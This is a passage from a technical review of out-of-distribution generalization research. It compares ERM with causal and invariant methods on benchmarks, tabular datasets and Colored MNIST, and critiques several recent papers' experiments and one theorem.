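Even a dataset that looks harmless on average may contain such cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for examples on which models that do better in training do worse. Such a search will usually find a few examples, so what matters is how many there are. In some benchmarks they made up more than half of the test set, and the examples in each subset shared a recognizable meaning.

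Whether a benchmark without reversals is misspecified depends on its purpose. It cannot show that ERM is safe against misleading features. But if its domains are typical of those users encounter, ERM's success on it is a good reason to use ERM.

Like the rotated images, the image benchmarks do not test extrapolation in the formal sense of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because no reweighting of photographs, paintings and cartoons, even with negative weights, produces sketches. ERM's accuracy on sketches is therefore evidence about extrapolation in the everyday sense, but it neither confirms nor refutes theorems about reweighting.

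### Causal features on real tables

Evidence from outside image classification is also unfavourable to one of the main alternatives to ERM. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains. For each task, they compared models trained only on the features that plausibly cause the outcome with models trained on all the features.

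Models trained on all the features were more accurate in every task than models trained only on the causal features, in both familiar and new domains. Their accuracy also fell no more from familiar domains to new ones. Methods designed to find causal or invariant rules did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the relation to the outcome changes between domains for several of the supposedly causal features, but is stable for some of the other features. On this view, the experiments show that the assumptions behind causal prediction fail in these datasets, but do not test what happens when they hold. The objection is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives a practitioner with similar data no reason to discard features. Missing causes could explain the unstable relations, as in the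 earlier example of Zuo and Wang, since surveys and health records rarely include every cause of an outcome.

### Which extra domains help

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM does well when its training domains differ a lot from one another. They trained networks on two versions of Colored MNIST. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first training domain, and either 80% or 50% in the second. Accuracy on the usual reversed domain was:

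| Method | Training domains at 90% and 80% | Training domains at 90% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| ERM++ | 27.3% | 49.3% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The change raises ERM from far below random guessing to about chance level. ERM++'s better training procedure makes no difference here, although it produces large gains on the photographs and drawings in DomainBed.

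ERM, however, improves because the average agreement falls from 85% to 70%, which makes colour a weaker guide. The difference between the training domains has no effect on ERM, since pooling equal amounts of data from domains at 90% and 50% gives exactly the same distribution, and so the same predictor, as pooling two identical domains at 70%. The experiment changes both the difference and the average, so it cannot separate their effects. At 70%, colour is still slightly more reliable than these networks' predictions from shape, which is consistent with ERM's failure to do better than guessing. IRM does use the difference between domains, and it gains much more.

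Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same problem. Their more varied dataset also has much more noise in the misleading feature, and that alone would make ERM rely on it less.

The paper's main theorem cannot be right as stated. It bounds the share of domains in which an estimated rule is far from the true one, and it is stated to hold for any estimate. With 1,000 domains and the largest difference between domains that the theorem permits, the bound is about 4% at 95% confidence. But an estimate could ignore the data and be far from the true rule in every domain.

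Experiments with an additional training domain also support the explanation based on averages. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Accuracy on the worst held-out domain remained far below the median when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, but came much closer to the median when they agreed 20% of the time.

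With the 10% domain held out, the first addition leaves the average agreement between colour and label in training at 80%, so colour remains the better guide. The second lowers it to 63%, so shape becomes the better guide. The 10% domain is still outside the new training range of 20% to 90%, so ERM can do well there while extrapolating.
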